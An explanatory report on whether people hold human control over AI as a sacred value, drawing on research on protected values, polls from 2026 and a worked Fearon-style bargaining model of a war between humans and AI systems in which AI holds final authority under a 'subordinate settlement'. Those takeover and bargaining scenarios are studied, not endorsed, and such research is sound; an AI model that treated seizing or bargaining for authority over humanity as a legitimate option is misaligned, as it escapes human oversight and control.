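# Do people treat human control over AI and the future as non-negotiable?

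## Why it matters whether human control can be bargained away

Human control over AI is the principle that people should make the final decisions about what AI systems do. In September 2026, about eight in ten American adults called it "extremely" or "very" important for their government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Yet the share of Americans using AI for personal purposes rose from 45% in late 2024 to 68% in the summer of 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

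The two findings may not conflict. People may believe that no benefit could justify giving up human control, but see no threat to it in a chatbot that plans dinner. Or they may value control highly but still give it up gradually if they get enough in return.

Campaigners already say that human control over AI can't be bargained away. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signers range from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon, opens its list of principles with "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable". *New Poll* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, also uses "non-negotiable" in the heading of a set of survey results. But voters in that survey only rated principles, or chose between human control and faster, more independent AI. Nobody asked them what benefit, if any, would persuade them to give up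 control, so a voter who would trade it for a cure for cancer could have given the same answers as one who would never give it up.

### Three meanings of control

"Human control" covers at least three things, and the declaration contains all of them.

Human control sometimes means deciding a particular matter oneself, such as whom to hire, which treatment to have or which road to take. Delegation means letting another person or a system decide instead. The declaration allows delegation as long as humans choose "how and whether" to delegate, so a person who freely lets an AI system manage their savings has given up the decision without breaking the principle.

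Sometimes human control means being able to correct an AI system or shut it down. The declaration calls for an off-switch and the authority to override. People can keep this kind of control while delegating nearly everything. The owner of a fully automated warehouse may go months without making a decision about it and still be able to stop it in a minute.

And sometimes it means that humanity holds final authority over its collective future, including its laws, its borders, what it builds and what it becomes. The declaration's clause on "societal lock-in" warns against AI development that would irreversibly limit people's agency over that future. If AI systems settled all the large questions and no human institution could overrule them, humanity would have lost this authority even if people still chose their own work, homes and spouses.

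Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. Letting an app pick the route to work reveals very little about whether someone would accept government by AI. Objecting to AI decisions now also doesn't show that someone would always object. Rutgers found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make an unsupervised final call on hiring, loans or parole, but some of the others may doubt that current systems are accurate or fair, and might change their minds if the systems improved. Survey questions also often combine different kinds of control. One item in the Future of Life Institute survey combined deciding what to delegate, understanding what AI systems are doing and being able to stop them, so a "yes" could have come from someone who cared about only one of the three.

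In practice, the three can affect one another. A population that has delegated most of its decisions for a generation may find an off-switch hard to use, because it no longer knows how to run things without the system. But this is a possible result of delegation, and people can delegate without intending or noticing it.

### Values with a price and values without one

A person with a strong preference for something wants it badly but would still give it up for enough of something else. The cognitive scientist Sloman, in *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, gives the example of a house buyer deciding how much extra commuting to accept for each additional square foot of floor space. Even a buyer who loathes commuting would accept more of it for a large enough house.

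A sacred value, which psychologists also call a "protected value", is one its holder refuses to trade for any amount of money, comfort or other ordinary goods. It need not be religious. Sloman gives the example of a person who does not eat meat. That person never has to weigh the price or taste of a sirloin, so cutting the price in half makes no difference. In Sloman's account, sacred values get their force from replacing the hard work of comparing one good with another with a rule about what to do.

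People do not always know whether they would compromise on a value, and they have reasons to overstate their commitment. Tetlock (2003) concluded in *Thinking the unthinkable*, from research on such trade-offs, that many people who call a value absolute accept a compromise once somebody rewords it. So when a campaigner or survey respondent calls human control "non-negotiable", that alone is weak evidence that they would refuse every compromise.

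The two kinds of value are easiest to tell apart in what this report calls a subordinate settlement, a peaceful arrangement in which humans are safe and provided for but AI systems hold final authority. The ordinary objections to AI rule are that it might impoverish, neglect or kill people. A subordinate settlement excludes those harms by definition, so the only remaining question is who is in charge. Someone with a strong preference for human authority would consider the other terms before deciding, whereas someone who holds it sacred would refuse without considering them.

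### What a refusal would cost

Research on war gives a reason to care about the difference. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started by asking why two sides fight when a peaceful division of the spoils should nearly always leave both better off, since fighting destroys things they both value. The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, has applied Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AI systems whose goals differ from theirs.

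Suppose the stake is worth 100 to whoever wins it. AI systems would win a conflict with probability 0.8, and fighting would cost each side 10. The values of fighting are then

- for humans, 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10
- for the AI side, 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70

Humans gain from any peaceful split that gives them more than 10. The AI side gains from any split that leaves it more than 70, which means giving humans less than 30. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives humans between 10 and 30 to conflict. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting. Better odds for the AI side lower the range but don't eliminate it. Very good odds also shorten it, because no split can give humans less than 0. If the AI side's chance of winning were 0.95, humans would expect to lose 5 by fighting, and both sides would prefer any split that gave humans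 between 0 and 15 to conflict.

Now suppose final authority goes with the larger share, so every split in the range is a subordinate settlement. If humans refuse all such settlements, no deal is possible and the two sides fight. The fight destroys 20 of the 100, and humans get an expected 10 when they could have had up to 30 for certain.

In this example, a strong dislike of being ruled mostly would not produce the same result. Suppose living under AI authority lowers the value of an outcome to humans by 50, whatever share they receive. A peaceful split now looks much worse, but so does fighting, because humans who fight have a 0.8 chance of ending up subordinate anyway. Fighting is worth 10 − 0.8 × 50 = −30, while a split that gives humans a share *x* is worth *x* − 50. Humans still do better with any share above 20, and the AI side would still concede anything below 30. The penalty would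 have to reach 100, as much as the entire stake, to rule out every deal. A smaller penalty only narrows the range of acceptable deals, while a refusal that does not depend on the terms rules them all out.

Bluffing complicates this. Fearon points out that leaders know their own willingness to fight better than their opponents do, and can gain by misrepresenting it. Humans who convinced the AI side that they would reject anything below 29 might be offered 29 instead of 11. So even people who would settle for less can gain by calling control sacred. But the AI side may come to treat every such declaration as a bluff, including the sincere ones, and make offers that humans really will refuse.

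### Stakes that will not divide

The idea of issue indivisibility, that a dispute can end in war because the thing in dispute can't be divided, also comes from Fearon's article. The bargaining range exists only if splits inside it are feasible. Fearon's example is the quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War, since the throne could not be divided between two princes. Final authority over humanity's future looks rather similar, at least if it means that one side can overrule the other on everything.

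Fearon thought this explanation of war logically sound but less convincing than two others: that the sides hide information about their strength and resolve, and that they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Most disputes have many parts, and a side that loses on one can gain on another. One side can also pay the other, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. If that fails, they can take turns or draw lots. Fearon notes that Mafia families seem to have avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

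Sacred values are a problem for this argument because its main remedy is a side-payment to compensate the loser, and people who hold a sacred value refuse compensation. Sometimes the offer itself does harm. Sloman describes research in which financial offers left Palestinians and Jews more outraged and more willing to use violence.

Powell (2006) argued against Fearon that a bargaining range survives even when the stake is indivisible, and that the real obstacle is commitment. In the example above, the two sides could agree to draw lots for final authority, with a 0.25 chance for humans. Humans would expect 25 and the AI side 75, and both would do better than by fighting. Even people who put infinite weight on human authority should prefer this lottery to war, since it gives them a 0.25 chance of keeping that authority instead of 0.2. They would reject it only if they objected to *agreeing*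 to AI rule under any circumstances. Surveys seldom separate that objection from putting infinite weight on human authority.

But the loser would have a reason to reject the result. If the AI side lost the draw, it would get nothing, but it could still start a fight worth 70 to it. If humans lost, they could still start one worth 10 to them. Both sides can see this beforehand, so neither has much reason to rely on the draw.

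Writers on AI conflict have mostly focused on such failures of trust and information. Goldstein's paper concentrates on them and does not discuss indivisible stakes, though the AI Safety Book, a textbook, lists indivisibility among the things that could move humans and AI agents from negotiation to conflict. One of Goldstein's arguments shows how hard it is to separate indivisibility from problems of trust. A bargain over an off-switch is also a bargain over power, because accepting the switch weakens AI systems and giving it up weakens humans. The same is true of final authority. In principle, humans might keep it and let AI systems have 75 of the 100 in resources. But whoever holds final authority can revise the division later, so the AI side would have to trust humans not to take the 75 back.

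When a study asks people whether they would accept AI rule, some will refuse because they expect the AI side to break its word. Guarantees could in principle win them over, so their refusal is not evidence that they treat human control as a sacred value. Others would refuse even if they were certain that the AI side would keep every promise, and only their refusal makes human control an indivisible stake.

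Goldstein also restricts the model to AI systems of roughly human-level power, arguing that bargaining models do not apply when one side is so much stronger that it would lose almost nothing by fighting. In the example, if the AI side's cost of fighting fell from 10 to 1, the most it would concede to humans would fall from 30 to 21. If it also became certain to win, it would concede no more than 1. Human attitudes to a settlement therefore matter most while humans can still inflict serious losses on the AI side, however long that lasts.

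### What publics feel and what governments would sign

The example treats "humans" as one player with one set of preferences. Fearon treats each state the same way, and Goldstein leaves aside the motives of particular leaders and interest groups. In reality, governments, perhaps only a few of them, would probably negotiate any settlement, and they may accept different terms than their citizens would.

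A government that took the 0.8 seriously might accept terms that most of its citizens found revolting, or it might want to accept them but not dare. Fearon suspected that when leaders treat an issue as indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the issue itself. Rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries traded territory fairly freely, but their successors could not, partly because nationalism had made such trades politically riskier at home.

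A sacred value can have this effect even when only a minority holds it. According to the Library of Social Science (2016), a 2010 study found that Iran's nuclear program had become sacred to only about 13% of Iranians, but this group tended to be close to the regime. A poll on whether most people would compromise could therefore be a poor guide to what a government would do.

There is also some evidence that leaders refuse the same trades as their publics. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, drew on surveys of publics in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and interviews with leaders. Edge's *How Words Could End a War* recounts one such interview, with Mousa Abu Marzook, then deputy chairman of Hamas. Marzook rejected a peace without a right of return for Palestinian refugees and grew angry when the interviewers added American aid to the offer, saying, "No, we do not sell ourselves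 for any amount." He was more receptive to an Israeli apology, as a beginning. A few interviews cannot show how leaders in general would behave, and negotiators have good reason to sound immovable. Still, these interviews count against the assumption that officials will quietly trade away whatever their citizens call sacred.

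## How researchers tell a non-negotiable value from a strong preference

Psychologists count anger at an offer among the signs that someone holds a value sacred, and Abu Marzook reacted this way when he turned down American aid. The other signs are refusing at any price, being indifferent to quantity, wanting moral cleansing after merely thinking about a trade, and resisting more when the offer improves. People with an ordinary strong preference can show some of these signs too, so one sign alone proves little.

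### Refusal at any price

Researchers usually begin by asking people directly. In an unpublished manuscript from 1997, Lim and Baron describe asking students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States about 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries or logging untouched forests. For each action, students could say that they did not oppose it, would allow it only if the benefits were great enough, or would not allow it "under any circumstances". Lim and Baron counted only the last answer as a protected value. They had picked actions likely to provoke that answer, and students gave it about 55% of the time, with no significant difference among the three countries.

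In *Religion, group threat and sacred values*, Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues (2012) asked more than 300 Americans to choose between pairs of opposing statements, on subjects from belief in God to Macs and PCs, and then to say whether any sum of money would persuade them to switch sides. On average, they refused for 22 of the 31 statements. This high number suggests that people refuse readily when the offer is hypothetical. But Berns and colleagues, who devised the list, had found that such refusals strongly predicted whether people would auction off their position for real money.

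Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that it is coherent to think of a sacred value as having infinite weight. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, describe the practical problem: an infinite value outweighs everything else, and nobody can spend all their resources on one thing. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed instead that such values are rules about actions, not their consequences. Someone with a rule against lying refuses to lie, but does not try to minimize the number of lies in the world. Someone with a rule against ever agreeing to be governed by AI would likewise refuse the lottery over final authority described earlier, even though refusing makes AI rule slightly more likely.

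### Indifference to quantity

Baron and Spranca predicted that if a protected value is a rule about acts, the amount of damage would matter less to people than whether anyone commits the act. They also expected people with protected values to feel a moral obligation, to be especially concerned with their own part in the matter, to get angry at being asked to trade, and to engage in wishful denial that any trade is necessary. In five experiments, each of these signs was associated with refusal to trade.

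Lim and Baron's figures help address the objection that people who refuse to trade simply feel more strongly. They separate students who opposed an action but would allow it for a large enough benefit from students who opposed it absolutely. The percentages are the share who agreed with each statement, averaged over the 20 actions.

| Statement | Opposed, but would trade | Opposed absolutely |
|---|---|---|
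| It is worse if twice as many people do this | 50% | 36% |
| Nobody should invest in a company or government that does this | 51% | 84% |
| This would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it fine | 62% | 87% |
| People who say anyone needs to do this are just looking out for themselves | 60% | 85% |
| Thinking about this makes me angry (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.25 | 4.29 |

The first row is the hardest to explain by strength of feeling, since the students who objected most cared least about the amount. In the last row, students who did not oppose an action at all scored 3.29 for anger, about the same as those who opposed it but would trade, and only those who refused absolutely scored higher.

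Lim and Baron also checked for bluffing by asking whether it was all right to exaggerate one's opposition in public. Absolutists agreed slightly more often than other opponents overall (50% against 43%), but less often on nine of the 20 actions. Bluffing therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the absolute answers, at least among students with nothing to bargain for.

Indifference to quantity is, however, the least reliable of these signs. In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, people said whether they would allow policies that risked harms such as the extinction of a species, with the number of harms varying from 1 to 125. People with protected values allowed fewer of the policies overall, but increasing the number of harms reduced their willingness about as much as it reduced everyone else's. The Association for Psychological Science's *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making*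 reports that Bartels and Medin also found that protected values do not always make people indifferent to quantity. People are apparently more willing to say that the amount is irrelevant than to ignore it when they choose.

### Anger and moral cleansing

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied how people react to merely thinking about a forbidden exchange. In their first experiment, undergraduates from campus political groups judged five routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, adoption rights for orphans, or a substitute to serve one's jail sentence. On a seven-point index of outrage, the taboo purchases averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. The libertarians, only 12 people, hardly minded either kind, so what counts as taboo can differ between communities.

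The researchers also invited the students to volunteer to help oppose a fictitious ballot proposition that would legalize the sale of adoption rights. Half received the invitation before they read the list of purchases and half afterward. Among liberals, willingness to help averaged 4.35 out of 7 for those invited before reading and 5.68 for those invited after. Among conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. The researchers' explanation was that just considering the exchanges, without selling anything or approving of any sale, left the students feeling tainted, and volunteering was a way to feel clean again.

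In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, there was only one liver, and saving Johnny meant letting a six-year-old die. Robert either decided quickly and easily or agonized over the decision.

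Readers of the taboo version were most outraged when Robert thought for a long time and kept the money (5.71 out of 7) and least outraged when he saved Johnny at once (1.51). When he saved Johnny after long thought, outrage was still 3.43, because readers blamed him for needing to think about it. In the tragic version, readers were less outraged when he agonized over the choice (3.18) than when he found it easy (4.37).

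If people regard AI rule as taboo, a government that studied an offer of it for months before rejecting it might lose more support than one that rejected it immediately. But if they regard the choice as tragic, because refusing would mean a war that would kill many of them, they may expect their leaders to take their time.

Moral cleansing is weaker evidence of a sacred value than anger is. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have had practical motives. A list of taboo sales could make legal baby-selling seem a more real threat, and a story about a dying boy could make organ donation seem more urgent. These two experiments also did not separate people who would refuse any price from people who only wanted a higher one.

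### When a better offer makes things worse

The most informative test compares how people respond to a bad deal and to an improved version of it. Someone with only a preference, however strong, should dislike the improved version less. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports this test on 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

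All the participants opposed compromise on the issues studied. The researchers classed as moral absolutists those who would still refuse a compromise however great the benefit to their people. Among settlers, 46% said giving up part of the Land of Israel was never permissible, whatever the benefit. Among students, 54% rejected any compromise over both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and more than 80% of refugees rejected any compromise over the right of return.

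The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of a peace deal. The first, a taboo deal, required a compromise on the issue. The second added money or a peaceful life to that deal. The third was the taboo deal, except that the adversary also gave up something it held sacred. Each group considered two sets of deals, one of which appears here. All the deals led to a two-state solution.

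| Group | Taboo deal | Added incentive | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The US gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to their homes in Israel | The US and EU give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
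| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The concessions were meant to have no practical value. For example, the settlers' basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel, so it made no practical difference if Palestinians also renounced the right of return.

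As economists would expect, the incentive reduced anger and support for violent opposition to the deal among settlers and students who were not absolutists. Among absolutist settlers, students and refugees, it *increased* both. Incentives other than money had the same effect. For example, one of the refugees' deals offered a life of peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence.

The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Compared with the basic deal, they roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, they cut the odds of intense support for a violent response to about a quarter. The concessions did not seem to increase confidence that either side would carry out the deal, so greater trust probably does not explain the change.

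The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily. The main result would still be significant under two-tailed tests, because the *p*-values for settlers and students were at most about 0.0065, and doubling them leaves them well under the usual limit of 0.05. The evidence that symbolic concessions made settlers less supportive of violence is weaker, with a one-tailed *p*-value of about 0.06.

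A bigger limitation is that the deals were hypothetical, and participants only reported what they felt and whether they would support violence. The incentives were also modest. People who get angrier when offered $1,000 a year per family might not react the same way to $100,000. Absolutists may also have differed from the others in ways besides holding the issue sacred, but because the deals were randomly assigned, the incentive itself caused the change within each group.

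Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2011), in *Psychology out of the Laboratory*, list further studies that found the same backfire effect among students at Indonesian Islamic schools, Indian Muslims over Kashmir, Indian Hindus over the Babri Mosque, and Iranians over their country's nuclear program. In the Iranian study, described in Scientific American's *A Taboo Exchange*, 75 participants considered a deal in which Iran would disarm and the United States would cut military aid to Israel. Half of them read a version that also paid Iran $40 billion. Those who held the nuclear program sacred expected Iranians to be angrier at the version with the money, but dividing 75 people by both deal and attitude leaves small groups. Each of these studies also shares at least one author with the 2007 paper, so they are better evidence that the effect extends to other disputes than that other research teams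 can reproduce it.

A related 2005 survey asked Palestinians how acceptable it would be for a "martyr's" family to request compensation of 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 Jordanian dinars. They generally found compensation unacceptable, and the larger the sum, the less acceptable they found it.

### Absolutes that give way

Tetlock concludes that many people compromise when a taboo trade is reworded to seem either routine or tragic. Selling organs for transplant is an example of the tragic wording. According to Scientific American, people are more willing to accept such sales when they hear that this is the only way to prevent deaths. They then see a conflict between two sacred values, and they deliberate instead of reacting with outrage.

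Attitudes to paying organ donors also suggest that absolutists can be a minority even among a practice's opponents. In a Johns Hopkins University study quoted at Econlib, only 21% of those who opposed payment said they would do so whatever its effect on the supply of organs. This is consequence insensitivity, which means keeping an objection even if the practice proves beneficial. The other opponents would presumably accept payment if it increased the supply enough.

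Baron and Leshner tried to get people to talk themselves out of their absolute positions. They suspected that some people who say no benefit could justify destroying a rainforest had not considered a benefit as large as a cure for cancer. In their first experiment, 50 students gave absolute answers to 57% of questions about topics such as child labor and clear-cutting. The interviewer then asked for counterexamples. Students could think of one for about half of their absolute answers but changed only about 10% of them.

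A later experiment with 63 people found a bigger effect. Among participants who tried to think of counterexamples for half of the items, absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on those items and stayed at about 46% on the others. Of the 51 absolute answers challenged in the whole experiment, people gave up 17, could find no counterexample to 18, and stood by the other 16 despite having just written one down.

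Most of the counterexamples involved trading like for like, such as one species for several others. Letting two species of fish die out to save twenty is closer to a tragic trade-off, between two sacred values, than to a taboo one, between a sacred value and something like money. The 17 answers that people gave up therefore overstate how many of their values they would trade for something like money.

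Small risks were more effective at getting people to compromise on values they had called absolute. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill some of those who ate it or wipe out wild species. Some said they would accept it only if there were no harm, or not even then. Yet when the benefit was certain, this group approved the wheat 43% of the time at a 1 in 10 million chance of harm, and about 8% of the time at a 1 in 10 chance. The researchers note that they may have treated 1 in 10 million as zero. Either way, people who would never hand over final authority to AI in one step might accept a long series of measures that each carried a tiny risk of losing it.

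Baron and Leshner called protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". Ginges and colleagues replied that evidence like theirs came mainly from North American undergraduates considering unrealistic scenarios. The participants in Ginges and colleagues' own research lived in the West Bank and Gaza and answered questions about their homes, holy places and state. In 2011 Ginges and colleagues criticized psychology in general for relying too heavily on laboratory studies of students.

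The reply is fair but does not settle the matter, because Ginges and colleagues never asked their absolutists to think of counterexamples. Some of the 46% of settlers might have relented if they had been asked. Other evidence suggests that protected values can resist at least one kind of rewording. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) gave people environmental choices and described the same outcomes either positively or negatively. The wording clearly affected participants with few protected values but had no effect on those with strong ones.

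Both sides may be right about the situations they studied. Baron and Leshner's subjects looked for exceptions on their own, with no opponent present, while the settlers and refugees were reacting to an offer of payment for something they did not want to sell. A person could admit in private that some benefit would justify a compromise and still be furious when an enemy offers it. An AI system proposing terms to humanity would be in the enemy's position, so the field experiments seem the better guide to how people would react to its first offer. The laboratory work may be more informative about what they would think a year later.

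### The same experiment for AI rule

None of the experiments above concerned AI, but the three-deal design would transfer to a subordinate settlement fairly easily. The first step is to ask whether people would let AI systems hold final authority over humanity's future, using Lim and Baron's three answers. Anyone who answers "not under any circumstances" counts as a moral absolutist. Researchers would then assign participants at random to one of three settlements:

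- *Basic.* AI systems hold final authority over laws, borders and the building of new AI. Humans are safe and keep their homes and present incomes.
- *Incentive.* The same, and the AI systems cure most diseases and double everyone's income.
- *Symbolic.* The same as the basic settlement, and the AI systems formally acknowledge that humans had a rightful claim to govern themselves and apologize for overriding it.

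Participants would rate their outrage and their support for violent resistance from 0 to 100. The outrage scores below are invented to illustrate what each kind of value would produce.

| Kind of value | Basic | Incentive | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 60 | 45 | 58 |
| Sacred value | 70 | 80 | 55 |
| Pseudo-sacred value | 70 | 55 | 66 |

People in the bottom two rows give the same answer to the opening question and react equally badly to the basic settlement. They differ most clearly in their response to the incentive, which raises outrage by 10 points among those who hold the value as sacred and lowers it by 15 among those for whom it is pseudo-sacred.

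Averages could easily hide this. Suppose 40% of the sample holds human control sacred and the other 60% has a strong preference. The incentive then lowers average outrage from 64 to 59, and a pollster who reported only those averages would conclude that better terms win people over. Analyzing absolutists separately might not reveal the backfire either. If half of them held a pseudo-sacred value, their average would fall from 70 to 67.5, and the results would show no backfire. One remedy is to have absolutists try to think of counterexamples a week beforehand, then analyze those who still refuse as a separate group.

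The study would need roughly 735 participants if 40% of them hold a sacred value and scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. That would put about 98 people with a sacred value in each condition, enough for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point rise with a two-tailed test.

Mistrust is the hardest thing to control for. A very generous offer from a powerful AI system may look like a trick, which would increase outrage for reasons unrelated to sacred values. The description should state that the AI systems cannot break the terms, and participants should rate how much they believe this, much as Ginges and colleagues measured confidence that each peace deal would succeed. Another group could be offered the same cures and income with humans still in charge. If that group were also suspicious, the benefits themselves would be causing the suspicion.

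The symbolic concession is also hard to adapt, because people may not believe that an AI system has sacred values to give up, whereas Israelis and Palestinians know that the other side does. An apology from an AI system could therefore seem empty or even insulting. Researchers would also have to confirm that the apology does not make people feel safer or better off. Ginges and colleagues tested this separately for their own concessions.

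Two additions would make the results more useful. The first is to vary the incentive, for instance by raising incomes by 10%, 100% or 1,000%. If human control is only a strong preference, opposition should weaken as the sum grows, and the increase that half of the participants accept is a rough price for it. If human control is sacred, outrage should stay the same or rise, as it did when the compensation for martyrs' families went up. The second is a tragic version, in which the basic settlement is the only way to avoid a war that would kill a billion people. Someone who rejected doubled incomes but accepted AI rule to prevent the war would still hold human control sacred, because they gave it up only to save lives.

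## What polls find when they ask about human control of AI

None of the main AI polls of 2026 used a design like that. Pollsters mostly asked people whether they agreed with keeping AI under human control, or how important they found it, without offering anything in exchange for giving it up. These polls also covered only Americans, and people elsewhere might answer differently.

### The main results

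About eight in ten adults want their government to keep AI under human control, according to a poll by the AP-NORC Center, which is run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the center interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Participants rated how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Republicans and Democrats gave human control similar ratings, although 76% of Democrats and only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

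According to Fortune, about as many people gave a high rating to protecting workers as to human control. About half gave a high rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Participants could call every goal extremely important, because rating one highly did not lower the others. Governments routinely trade worker protection against other goals, for example when they set a minimum wage or sign a trade deal. Since people rated worker protection about as highly as human control, a high rating cannot show that they treat human control as non-negotiable.

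Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". When Quinnipiac offered four views on what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose the strictest option, which was to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

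At the end of September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. In the poll, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

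It is hard to say what the 58% objected to. Someone who expects humans to lose control and terrible things to follow has a reason to oppose superintelligence, even if they would happily live under a version that treated them well. It would have helped to ask opponents whether they would still object if humans were certain to stay in control, and whether they would still object if humans lost control but were certain to be safe. People who would object only in the second case are objecting to the loss of control itself.

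Fear of AI makes the other polls harder to interpret in the same way. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Anyone with that concern has a practical reason to want humans in control, whether or not they also value control for its own sake.

### "Not until" is a condition

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls Americans about advanced AI, asked more detailed questions about control than the other pollsters did. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, and AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording. Voters agreed or disagreed with three statements about control:

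| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| There should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| There is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI as it grows more powerful, and Congress should make sure the risk is addressed | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them" | 82% | 8% | 10% |

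The statement in the last row, which 82% agreed with, sets a condition ("not until") rather than a permanent prohibition. Someone who thinks nobody should ever build AI smarter than humans can agree with it, and so can an engineer who expects to demonstrate control soon and then start building. They disagree about what should happen once a company has demonstrated control, which the question does not cover.

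Several other polls also asked about a halt that would last until a condition was met, but their condition concerned safety. Quinnipiac's strictest option would stop development until somebody can evaluate the systems' safety. Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. The AI Policy Institute's own version of a ban would last until research proved more powerful systems safe.

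An arrangement that keeps people safe but subordinate to AI could satisfy a demand for proof of safety but not a demand for proof of control. The wording "until it is proven safe" should therefore be enough for someone who mainly wants to avoid harm but too weak for someone who holds human control sacred. A pollster could ask half of a sample about proof of safety and the other half about proof of control, then follow up by describing AI systems that are safe but that no human can overrule. The difference between the halves would indicate how many people want control as well as safety.

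### What the forced choices add

A forced choice makes people pick between stated options, so it can reveal what they would give up. The AI Policy Institute offered voters three approaches to regulation, two at a time:

- *No regulation.* Users of AI models bear all the responsibility for illegal activity.
- *Guardrails.* Companies must build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to prevent AI from evading human control.
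- *Ban.* Building systems more powerful than today's is illegal "for the time being", until research shows that such systems would be safe.

Voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When they had to choose between guardrails and the ban, they preferred guardrails by 66% to 21%, so support for the ban was 42 points lower than when the alternative was no regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% support for the ban as mostly a rejection of no regulation, which seems right.

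Voters who reject more powerful AI on any terms probably make up no more than 21% of the sample, since they should choose the ban whatever the alternative is. That limit rises to about a third if everyone who was unsure is also counted. The true share could be much lower, because the proposed ban was temporary and some people who chose it presumably wanted it to end.

The choice between guardrails and the ban is much less informative about human control, because both options are meant to preserve it. Voters who think no benefit could justify losing control can still choose guardrails if they expect them to work. So the 66% cannot be counted as willing to trade control for more capable AI. To find people who are, the institute would have had to include an option in which humans lose control and get something in return.

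The same survey asked about local data centers. Given a choice between no data center and one with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred no data center. When the data center came with rules on safety, security and transparency, as well as job protections such as worker retraining, the share who preferred none fell by a third, to 38%, and 47% accepted the data center.

The 38% may not be absolutists about AI either. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, found that 65% opposed an AI data center in their community. When given three possible reasons, 72% of those opponents cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. People can reject the best terms on offer because those terms leave out what they care about, such as cheaper electricity.

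### Why the percentages run so high

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever its content. Agreeing with any of the AI Policy Institute's three statements about control meant favoring more of it, so this bias would have raised all three figures. But it cannot explain the majorities. Suppose 15% of the sample would agree with anything. Subtracting them from the 86% who supported an off switch leaves 71% of the sample, which is about 84% of the other respondents. Even if all the automatic agreers actually opposed an off switch, support for it would be 71%.

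A more serious problem is that the statements, including the one about an off switch, don't mention any drawbacks. Most of the institute's policy questions included an objection, and some of those produced much smaller majorities. For example, 55% of voters supported and 26% opposed working with other countries on shared safety standards, after reading opponents' warning that American development could slow while China's continued without restrictions. Because this is a different policy, the objection may not explain the whole gap between 55% and 86%.

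Nobody told the voters what kind of switch it would be, either. The institute acknowledges this, and its report describes several ways to control an AI system, from licensing the specialized chips needed to train it to cutting off a data center's power. A voter who pictured a button might not support chip licensing.

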